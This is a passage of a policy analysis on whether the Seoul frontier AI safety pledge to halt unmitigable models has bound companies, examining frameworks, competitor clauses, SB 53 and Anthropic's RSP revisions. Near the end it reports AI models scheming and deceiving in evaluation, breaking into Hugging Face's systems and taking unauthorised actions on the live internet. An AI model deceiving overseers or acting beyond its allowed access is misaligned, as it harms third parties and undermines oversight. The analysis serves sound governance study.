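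Magic addressed a case that the pledge does not clearly cover, where a company cannot tell how dangerous its model is. If its models exceed certain benchmark scores before it has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, Magic will halt development until the tests are ready. It may raise the scores that trigger this rule, with its board's approval and advice from outside experts. Naver wrote that it should deploy a system only if its safeguards have proven effective, which also makes deployment depend on evidence of safety, though "should" is weaker than "will". Cohere focused on more everyday harms, such as malware and discriminatory outputs, and did not explain when it would hold back a model.

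### The three oldest policies in 2025

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all revised their rules since Seoul. Anthropic's policy in force from May 2025 covered what would happen if a model needed the company's third level of safeguards before they were ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. If no such measures were available, Anthropic would replace the model with a less capable one, and for a security failure it would delete the model's weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place. The policy therefore addressed whether a company must withdraw a model it has already deployed, which the pledge leaves open.

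OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, set two capability thresholds. OpenAI would not deploy a model with "high" capability until safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. If a model had "critical" capability, OpenAI would halt development until it had "specified safeguards and security controls" that met the required standard. Specifying safeguards is easier than building them, but OpenAI separately required safeguards during the development of such models. The chief executive or a designee made the final decision and could accept any remaining risk. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

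Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in September 2025, required a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risk is acceptable, before external deployment. An "appropriate governance function" had to find the safety case adequate. For models that could speed up AI research, DeepMind applied the same check to large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI's framework also covered some AI agents that only its own staff would use. Amazon, by contrast, sometimes wrote that it would not "publicly" deploy a model. The Seoul text did not define "deploy", and the companies interpreted it differently.

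Another weakness of nearly all these rules is that they define only vaguely how safe a model must be after mitigation. The Frontier Model Forum describes frameworks as using two thresholds in sequence, one for dangerous capabilities and one for whether the model is safe enough once safeguards are in place. Companies have described the first in some detail, but for the second they mostly use words such as "adequate", "appropriate" and "acceptable". Because the pledge applies only after mitigation, it depends mainly on the second threshold.

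### Two attempts to grade the frameworks

In February 2025, days after the deadline, the watchdog non-profit The Midas Project (2025) published the first grades in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which assessed what the sixteen original signatories had published by 10 February. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. The Midas Project also criticised the companies' thresholds, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft, as vague and incomplete.

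The Midas Project was grading the whole commitment to adopt a framework, so its grades don't show whether a company had released a dangerous model or would stop developing or deploying one. The tracker mainly shows how late the signatories were, and a missed deadline is one of the easiest broken promises for an outsider to spot. The signatories had almost nine months to write their frameworks.

In a study first posted in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues looked more directly at stopping rules. They graded the twelve published frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The team graded only what companies had written in their frameworks, and gave lower scores to "we may consider"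 than to "we will".

One criterion was a policy to put development on hold. For full marks, a company had to commit to pausing development or deployment whenever it could not show that its safeguards met the required level. It also had to describe how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable and how it would withdraw a deployed model. This is stricter than the pledge, which does not clearly cover a company whose evidence is inconclusive.

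| Score for a policy to put development on hold | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |
| 25% | Amazon, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| 10% | Google DeepMind, Naver |
| 0% | Cohere |

No company scored above 50%. OpenAI lost marks because it did not address withdrawing a deployed model. Anthropic had clear rules for pausing training but used weaker language about deployment, promising to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Meta's commitment to stop was clear, but it applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

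Amazon scored 25% even though it wrote several times that it would not deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Stelling and colleagues gave it a low score because it never committed to pausing development, and because some passages ruled out only public deployment, which left it unclear whether the company could keep using a dangerous model internally. The score is fair on this criterion, but Amazon's promise about public release was firmer than those of several companies that scored as well or better.

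The scores for xAI and Microsoft are harder to defend. xAI got 50% for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable", wording that Stelling and colleagues themselves called heavily hedged. Microsoft got 25% for a plain promise to pause development and deployment. The criterion rewards details about withdrawing a model, and xAI mentioned a shutdown, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the companies' own sentences show more clearly than the scores which of them had promised to stop. The study discloses that SaferAI, the organisation behind it, had helped G42 write its framework.

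The overall grades are even less informative about the pledge, because the criterion on putting development on hold counts for only 3.25% of the total. It makes up 20% of a category that is worth 65% of one of four equally weighted parts. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A perfect stopping rule would have doubled Anthropic's score on this criterion to 100%, but raised its overall grade only from 34% to about 36%.

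METR's count and the scores from Stelling and colleagues also disagree most about Google DeepMind, which METR lists among the six companies with both kinds of condition but which scored 10%. Both results are reasonable because the two studies asked different questions. METR asked whether a company had described conditions for halting, which DeepMind had done, at least by implication. Stelling and colleagues asked how firmly the company had committed to stopping.

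### What companies wrote about competitors

The pledge makes no exception for a company if its rivals continue to develop or deploy models whose risks cannot be mitigated. By the end of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all written such an exception into their frameworks, in different forms.

Anthropic added its competitor clause in a footnote to version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024, and kept it in the 2025 versions. The clause would apply if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic wrote that it might then lower its own required safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in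 persuading the US government to regulate.

This exception was much wider than the one for extreme emergencies in Anthropic's first policy. It was also wider than the one METR proposed in 2023, which required a developer to campaign for regulation before using it. Anthropic also promised to campaign, but it could lower its safeguards first.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025 and summarised it in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements, on four conditions:

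- It would first rigorously confirm that the risk had really changed.
- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The last condition prevents two companies that follow the clause from endlessly lowering their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose OpenAI and a rival both had this clause. If the rival weakened its safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own to just above the rival's level. The rival could not then cite OpenAI as a reason to weaken its safeguards again, because OpenAI's would still be stronger. But a third developer with no safeguards would allow both to lower theirs to almost nothing, as long as they judged that this added little to the overall risk.

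Google DeepMind's February 2025 version was broader and had fewer conditions. DeepMind argued that certain mitigations have much less social value unless the whole field applies them. It described these mitigations as recommendations for the industry, and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The argument is strongest for protection against theft, because securing DeepMind's weights prevents little harm if a thief can easily steal an equally capable model from another company. It is weaker for a model that can do something no other model can, since a thief couldn't get that capability elsewhere.

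In version 3.0, seven months later, DeepMind wrote that security could be adequate if it matched what others applied to models with similar capabilities or risks. Unlike OpenAI, DeepMind did not have to do better than its rivals under this provision. Stelling and colleagues report that version 3.0 also formally allowed DeepMind to justify deploying a model by how little risk it added relative to competitors, a provision they did not find in version 2.0.

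Meta reached a similar result without a separate clause. It would stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and it restricted its framework to outcomes that nobody could yet achieve with existing tools. Once a competitor's model could enable the same catastrophe, Meta's model would arguably no longer be unique, so the threshold would not apply and Meta would not need to announce that it was lowering its safeguards. This makes Meta's condition harder to monitor than Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses, which required a public acknowledgement.

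| | What competitors have to do | What the company may then do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a capability threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards, posing a serious risk | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | Confirm the change, announce it, add no meaningful risk and stay more protective |
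| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protocols | Not adopt its own recommended protocols | None comparable |
| Meta, 2025 | Make the same outcome possible | Treat its model as below the critical threshold | None comparable |

The arguments for and against marginal risk apply to these clauses too. Stelling and colleagues add that relative standards depend on one another, so when one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the rest falls. The clauses are also hard to reconcile with the pledge, because they let a company treat the lack of a mitigation as less important without finding one.

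A company could still stop under any of these clauses, but the 2026 revisions moved further away from a commitment to do so. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. By mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing conditions about competitors. Its reviewers described this as a "moving goalpost".

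### When a company's own rule becomes law

The Seoul commitments were not legally binding, but two sets of rules now create legal duties around the frameworks that companies wrote to fulfil them. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover the developer's thresholds, its mitigations and how it reviews both when deciding "to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". The law therefore covers internal use, which the signatories in Seoul had left unclear.

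The duty to comply could give the pledge some force. If a developer covered by the law has written that it will not deploy a model above its threshold without adequate safeguards, and then deploys one anyway, it can face a fine for failing to comply with its own framework. The state would have to show only that the company broke its rule, not that the model caused harm or that the threshold was sensible. There was much less anyone could do about a breach of the Seoul text.

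But the same duty gives developers a reason to write vaguely. A developer that wrote that it "may" delay such a model could release it without clearly violating its framework, and so could one that described its review process and never mentioned stopping. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it decides whether to deploy a model, but doesn't require it to promise that it will decide against deployment. A company that firmly promised not to release the model would therefore take on the most legal risk, even if all three released the same one. Stelling and colleagues note that the law remains unclear about what would count as a violation, and that discretionary wording limits what anyone can enforce. They rightly consider the legal exposure from detailed commitments to be part of the accountability that frameworks should provide, but a company's lawyers may see that exposure as a reason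 to write fewer such commitments.

A company can also keep its ambitions and its legal duties in separate documents. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues graded the scaling policy because it was the more comprehensive of the two. If a regulator can enforce only the compliance framework, a promise that appears only in the scaling policy remains voluntary.

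Some evidence suggests that signatories softened their frameworks, but it doesn't show why. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in parts of its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The February draft had set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final version in August no longer contained them. Google DeepMind made its framework less specific between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 2.0 defined one threshold partly as doubling the rate of AI progress from 2020 to 2024, which version 3.0 changed to "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates. Google DeepMind also stopped naming the internal councils that review its decisions.

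Both companies made these changes before SB 53 became law, so the California duty cannot fully explain them, although the companies may have anticipated it. They may also have learned that their earlier rules were badly designed. Stelling and colleagues could not tell why the rules changed, because they found no clear justification. That is itself a failing, since the signatories had promised, in the text that AGORA keeps, to publish their reasons when their approaches changed. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially modify their frameworks, which should at least make it harder to weaken a rule unnoticed.

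The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains its own stopping rule. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign commit to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably soon become so, the company must take appropriate measures before proceeding.

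The Code's rule resembles the stricter sentence before the pledge in commitment IV, because under both, a company with inconclusive evidence should not proceed. The Code also applies before a model crosses the threshold, and it covers use as well as release. A company cannot escape the rule by deleting a sentence from its own framework, because the rule is in the Code.

Under the Code, each company still decides what risk is acceptable. It defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that its model has not reached. A company that wants more freedom can therefore loosen the threshold instead of the stopping rule, by setting a high tier or defining it relative to other models. The Future of Life Institute found signs of this problem in 2026. As the American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks,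 but some still lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who could decide to stop.

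## February 2026: Anthropic gives up its unilateral pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and dropped its 2023 promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) does not contain that commitment.

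Anthropic said its old policy had aimed to bring the absolute risk of its own models down to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The old policy was less strict than this suggests, because it had contained a competitor clause since October 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, concludes that all of the old commitments were conditional in principle, and that Anthropic has changed its starting point. It used to start from strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them only if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

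The new starting point matters most when Anthropic cannot tell what its competitors are doing. Anthropic is now free to continue in that situation, whereas the old policy kept the strict requirements in place.

### What Anthropic will do alone

In version 3.0, Anthropic lists four kinds of dangerous model. For each, it separates its own plans from its recommendations for all developers, and says it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations unilaterally.

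| What the model could do | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of others | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its current protections, such as filters, access controls and security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
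| Significantly help expert teams make new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against state-level theft |
| Sabotage an organisation that relies on it, making a later catastrophe more likely | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that models will not carry out such sabotage |
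| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log its AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish externally reviewed reports | A strong argument covering state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves |

Little changed in how Anthropic handled the risk of a novice with a biological weapon. Anthropic expected to keep meeting its own recommendation for this risk, though it would not guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. Williams and Freund confirm that Anthropic did not lower its existing protections.

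The gap is much wider for more capable models. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic recommends security roughly at the research organisation RAND's Level 4, which is meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing model weights. In its own plan, it promises only protections at least as strong as those it already has. For models that automate research, it says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

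Anthropic also removed an earlier checkpoint for automated research. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer promises this. They find it unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to meet even its remaining unilateral commitments.

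Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security and other safety work. Anthropic will grade its own progress toward these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the danger of its public models and some internal ones, and explains whether their benefits justify the risks.

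The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve these reports and decide whether to go ahead. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. In that case, Anthropic must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the danger from other companies' models.

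### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A of version 3.0 and apply in two of three scenarios. Both scenarios require a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defined for now as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not necessarily meet that definition, so the appendix might not require Anthropic to delay it.

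In the "Anthropic in the lead" scenario, Anthropic has built or is about to build a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained the catastrophic risk. But it may also end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic could therefore resume because a competitor had caught up, even if it had made no progress on safety.

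The scenario "Competitors have strong safety measures" applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until it judges its own overall risk reduction to be at least as good as theirs, but this obligation does not apply if even one of these competitors cannot make that argument.

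Under "general upleveling", if a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but "will not necessarily delay" while doing so.

Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that it is safe. Whether it has to delay depends on its competitors:

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Does Appendix A require a delay? |
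|---|---|
| None will have a comparable model soon | Yes, until Anthropic can make the argument or loses its lead |
| All those with comparable models can make the argument | Yes, until Anthropic matches them |
| One can make the argument and another cannot | No |
| None of those with comparable models can make the argument | No |
| It cannot tell how close or how safe they are | No |

The fourth row describes the most dangerous situation in the table because several companies have powerful models and none can show that its model is safe. If all of them had adopted Appendix A, none would have to stop. The appendix could help sustain a joint pause if every competitor visibly stopped work first, since Anthropic would then be in the lead, but it does not require any company to stop first.

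Anthropic admits that these commitments are limited and that it will often not know enough to tell which scenario applies. It hopes that companies will demonstrate their safety measures to one another to avoid a race to the bottom. This could work among a few open and careful developers, but the appendix does little to address a secretive or careless one.

### Anthropic's argument for going on

Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research and "advance the public benefit". Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

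Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the remarks in his blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Kaplan denied that the company was making a U-turn. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow development without regulators' involvement.

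In its announcement, Anthropic gave three more specific reasons for changing the policy then. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but its results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

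The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments had acted slowly and the emphasis had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The third reason was that a single company might be unable to meet the stricter requirements Anthropic expected to need later. RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

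Anthropic could have written easy requirements for its future safety levels and kept the pause clause. It rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy. This counts in its favour, since a pause clause that no model could ever trigger would have had very little value.

Like other arguments from marginal risk, the argument about competitors is much weaker for the first company to build a dangerous model. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to reach its thresholds first, a case that the old competitor clause did not cover. The scenario in which Anthropic is in the lead partly addresses this objection, but it covers only highly capable models and requires clear evidence of the lead.

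The claim that a careful company has to stay at the frontier to do useful safety research is also hard to test. It is plausible, because researchers need access to advanced models to study them. But any developer that considers itself careful can say the same, and the company making the claim profits from continuing development.

### How critics and Anthropic's staff responded

Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively to the new policy at first, then came to see it more favourably. They still thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A company sends a credible warning when it keeps a promise to pause, and attracts public scrutiny and perhaps regulators if it breaks it. They did not expect the same effect from a Risk Report that described the danger as unacceptable but still justified deployment.

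They defended the change by comparing it with the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise in writing and used the competitor clause to avoid pausing, but that would have given it an incentive to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could admit that it would not pause alone and publish more information instead. Williams and Freund preferred the last option, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely.

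Anthropic had options besides these three, and Williams and Freund suggest some. It could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before deploying models above a certain capability. Neither would have depended on competitors. They also argue that a company which blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic appeared to. They worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the Risk Reports, in most of which Anthropic still judges itself.

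Mowshowitz was angrier, though he thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance and thought this showed more integrity than quietly breaking the policy later. He complained that people had relied on the old promises. In an online exchange about the first policy, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the document. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

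Habryka nevertheless thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He and Mowshowitz both distinguished whether a company should keep a bad promise from whether it should be held accountable for making one, and much of the dispute was about the second question. Mowshowitz concluded that the new commitments amounted to statements of intent, and promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost.

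Several Anthropic employees defended the change, and he quotes them at length:

- Hubinger maintained that he had only said the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them.
- Sam Bowman said that Anthropic had misjudged the political environment and was working out which firm commitments would now be most effective.
- Drake Thomas considered version 3.0 an improvement, but felt something like grief for the spirit of the original. He said that the company and many employees, including himself, had presented the early commitments as much more ironclad than they should have.

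Thomas's admission makes it hard to blame the misunderstanding entirely on outsiders. Hubinger is right that a clear condition can still change, but people who heard that condition cited in response to doubts about Anthropic could reasonably have expected it to last.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argued that binding commitments are risky because companies know too little about the future to choose them well. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Karnofsky says that things might be different if there were strong political support for treating AI like nuclear power, and that "overreaching" can do harm. Mowshowitz replied that only public anger at a broken promise had enforced the old policy, so Karnofsky could hardly cite that anger as a reason to stop making promises.

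Speaking to TIME, Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on transparent risk reporting. But he saw the new policy as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. He also worried that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm.

The episode fits the critics' 2024 prediction that companies would discard their scaling policies once the policies became inconvenient, except that Anthropic acted earlier. It rewrote its policy before reaching the levels at which it expected the requirements to become impossible to meet alone, so it never had to choose between an expensive pause and an obvious breach.

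### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. The changes to Appendix A's wording were small, but changes elsewhere affected when its promises to delay would apply.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, added that the company could still pause development or deployment when none of the appendix's scenarios applied, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic called this and the other changes mostly clarifications. The addition corrects the impression that Anthropic had ruled out pausing unilaterally, but the company promised only to consider a pause.

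Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, includes the revisions made since then. In April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, which somewhat reduces Anthropic's control over who checks its work.

In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model now reaches it if it can replace the rare specialists, perhaps a few hundred people in the world, whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. This is harder to meet than the earlier requirement that the model significantly help such a team. But the weapon now only has to threaten a catastrophe comparable to COVID-19, rather than one far worse. Anthropic also suggests judging the need for specialists as if the best available AI models were those of 2023, so a competitor's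 newer model would not make Anthropic's look less dangerous under this threshold.

The July revision narrowed the definition of a highly capable model. Under version 3.1, a model could qualify if AI had made progress twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help. Under version 3.4, progress also has to be twice as fast as it was in the fastest extended period Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI.

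Suppose that AI development used to advance ninefold a year, in Anthropic's illustrative measure of computing power and efficiency combined. Without AI's help it would now advance only threefold a year, but AI tools bring it back to ninefold. A ninefold advance would take two years at the slower rate (3 × 3), so AI has doubled the rate of progress and the model would arguably qualify under version 3.1. Under version 3.4, progress would have to double from its earlier rate, which would mean an 81-fold advance in one year (9 × 9), so the model would not qualify on this ground.

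Anthropic says it narrowed the definition because the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and steady progress does not show that AI is about to accelerate itself. It still has a separate test, which a model would meet if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost. But Appendix A's promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, so under the narrower definition they apply less often.

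### Whether the new policy fits the Seoul pledge

Anthropic did not withdraw from the Seoul commitments when it rewrote its policy. On its page about voluntary commitments, Anthropic lists them as related to its safety frameworks, which suggests that it considers the two compatible. But it did not mention them when it announced version 3.0. Williams and Freund do not discuss them, nor does Mowshowitz in his post about broken promises. Gallagher touches on them by tracing the major American companies' frameworks back to what they agreed in Seoul. The UK government does not appear to have taken a public position on whether the new policy is consistent with the commitments.

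Suppose Anthropic builds a model that could replace the scarce specialists needed to make a new biological weapon. It has tried every available mitigation and still cannot argue convincingly that the model won't make well-resourced attackers more likely to cause a catastrophe. A competitor is about to release a similar model. Under version 3.4, Anthropic could keep its existing protections, explain in a Risk Report why it thinks the benefits justify the risk, and release the model.

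If Anthropic's threshold marks the point where the risk becomes intolerable without adequate mitigation, the pledge forbids going ahead when the risk stays above it. The pledge contains no exception for what competitors do or for a model's benefits. The new policy is even harder to reconcile with the stricter sentence before the pledge, because Anthropic's leaders can now go ahead without first concluding that the remaining risk is below a threshold.

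The best argument for Anthropic is that signatories choose their own thresholds. Anthropic could say that its listed capabilities only show where stronger safeguards are desirable, and that a risk is intolerable only when it outweighs the benefits or adds too much to the danger from other models. It would then still be keeping its pledge, but with a different threshold. However, the Seoul commitments require thresholds that somebody can assess, and Anthropic has not published a clear level at which the balance of risks and benefits becomes intolerable.

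Anthropic can also point out that the signatories allowed their approaches to "evolve" if they published their reasons. It published its own in unusual detail, with a changelog and an explanation of what had and had not worked. But the Seoul text links such changes to developments in the science. Anthropic's difficulty in interpreting biological tests clearly fits that description, but the political climate and the behaviour of competitors, which are not scientific developments, were central to its decision to stop promising a unilateral pause.

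Adopting version 3.0 did not in itself break the pledge. The policy does not require Anthropic to release a dangerous model, and the company could still keep its Seoul promise by stopping voluntarily. On the most natural reading, Anthropic would break the pledge if it developed or deployed a model whose risk it could not bring below its own threshold. Its new reporting rules would make such a breach easier to recognise, because it has promised to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when it argues that its contribution is small.

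## 2025 to December 2026: has the pledge ever stopped a model?

The pledge is not publicly known to have stopped any model. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each held back models or paused training over safety concerns, and some of these delays had drawbacks for the companies. But they attributed these decisions to their own safety standards and to a series of incidents in which AI agents had exceeded their instructions.

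To say that the pledge has bound a company, one would want to see four things:

1. A model crossed one of the company's thresholds, or the company expected it to.
2. The company judged that its mitigations could not keep the risk below the threshold.
3. It held the model back, at some cost to itself.
4. It did so because of the promise, and would otherwise have gone ahead.

The first two conditions come from the wording of the pledge. The third rules out easy cases, such as shelving a model that would not have sold. The fourth is the hardest to establish, because it depends on motives. A company that would have delayed a model anyway has kept the pledge, but the pledge did not affect its decision. From outside, the best evidence would be a company citing the pledge when it stopped a model, or stopping one when all its other interests favoured release.

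A case that fails this test is not a breach. A company could have shelved a model without telling anyone, which commitment VII arguably allows, so the test covers only cases that companies or reporters have disclosed.

### Models that may have reached a threshold and came out anyway

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Jared Kaplan told TIME that Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons. Anthropic therefore switched on its third level of safeguards for the first time. These included AI classifiers that scan the model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material, better jailbreak detection, and rewards for people who reported jailbreaks.

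The case partly meets the first condition but fails the second, because Anthropic considered these safeguards good enough. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, did advise against deploying an earlier version of the model because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version, as is normal in development, but did not have Apollo test it.

Critics also accused Anthropic of dropping one of its earliest promises before it released Opus 4. In 2023 the company had said it would define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third, describing both the dangerous capabilities and the tests that would warn of them. The policy in force at the release described the capabilities in general terms but did not include the detailed warning tests.

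Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated. It said its October 2024 revision had turned the levels into sets of safeguards, so the company no longer had to define the next level in advance. It added that changes to the policy go through a defined process that ends with the board. Anthropic had disclosed this change in a marked-up comparison of the two versions, but not in its main list of changes.

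The charge is fair if it is about the promise, but Anthropic did not break the rule in force, because it had changed that rule seven months earlier. It looks worse that Anthropic relaxed some of its security requirements about a week before the launch, when it presumably already knew a good deal about the model they would apply to. This is closer to what critics of the Seoul pledge had feared, because a company that adjusts its requirements just before a release is less likely to find that it cannot meet them.

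OpenAI's first models treated as "high" in biology followed the same path. The company applied the label to ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and to GPT-5-Thinking in August as a precaution, without firm evidence that either could help a novice cause severe harm. It judged its safeguards sufficient and launched both models. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also followed this pattern, with extra mitigations added after an early warning.

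A stopping rule could plausibly have helped in all these cases without stopping a model, because a company that knows it will have to hold back an unprotected model has a strong reason to finish the protections in time. But it is hard to see what the pledge added, since all three companies had published policies containing such a rule before they signed, in more detail than the Seoul text.

### Claude Mythos and its selected users

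Anthropic went further in April 2026 by withholding Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from general sale. It gave access only to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

This meets part of the third condition, since Anthropic gave up some sales, at least for a time. It also meets part of the second, because Anthropic evidently thought its safeguards were not ready for the general public. But the Seoul pledge was a promise not to deploy such a model "at all", and Anthropic did deploy this one, because it judged that restricting access was sufficient mitigation.

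The fourth condition probably fails. In its technical report for the model, Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. That policy is the main document through which Anthropic carries out its Seoul commitments, so the pledge probably did not cause the restriction. The restriction also did not last for the whole family of models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists a later version, Claude Mythos 5.2, among the models available to customers.

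### Training pauses and a cancelled launch, August and September 2026

The first pauses in training came after accidents. During an internal OpenAI test, several of the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks in August. Anthropic also had incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

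Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. It used the time to build real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed environments in which its models train. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Most of the training had resumed by 1 September.

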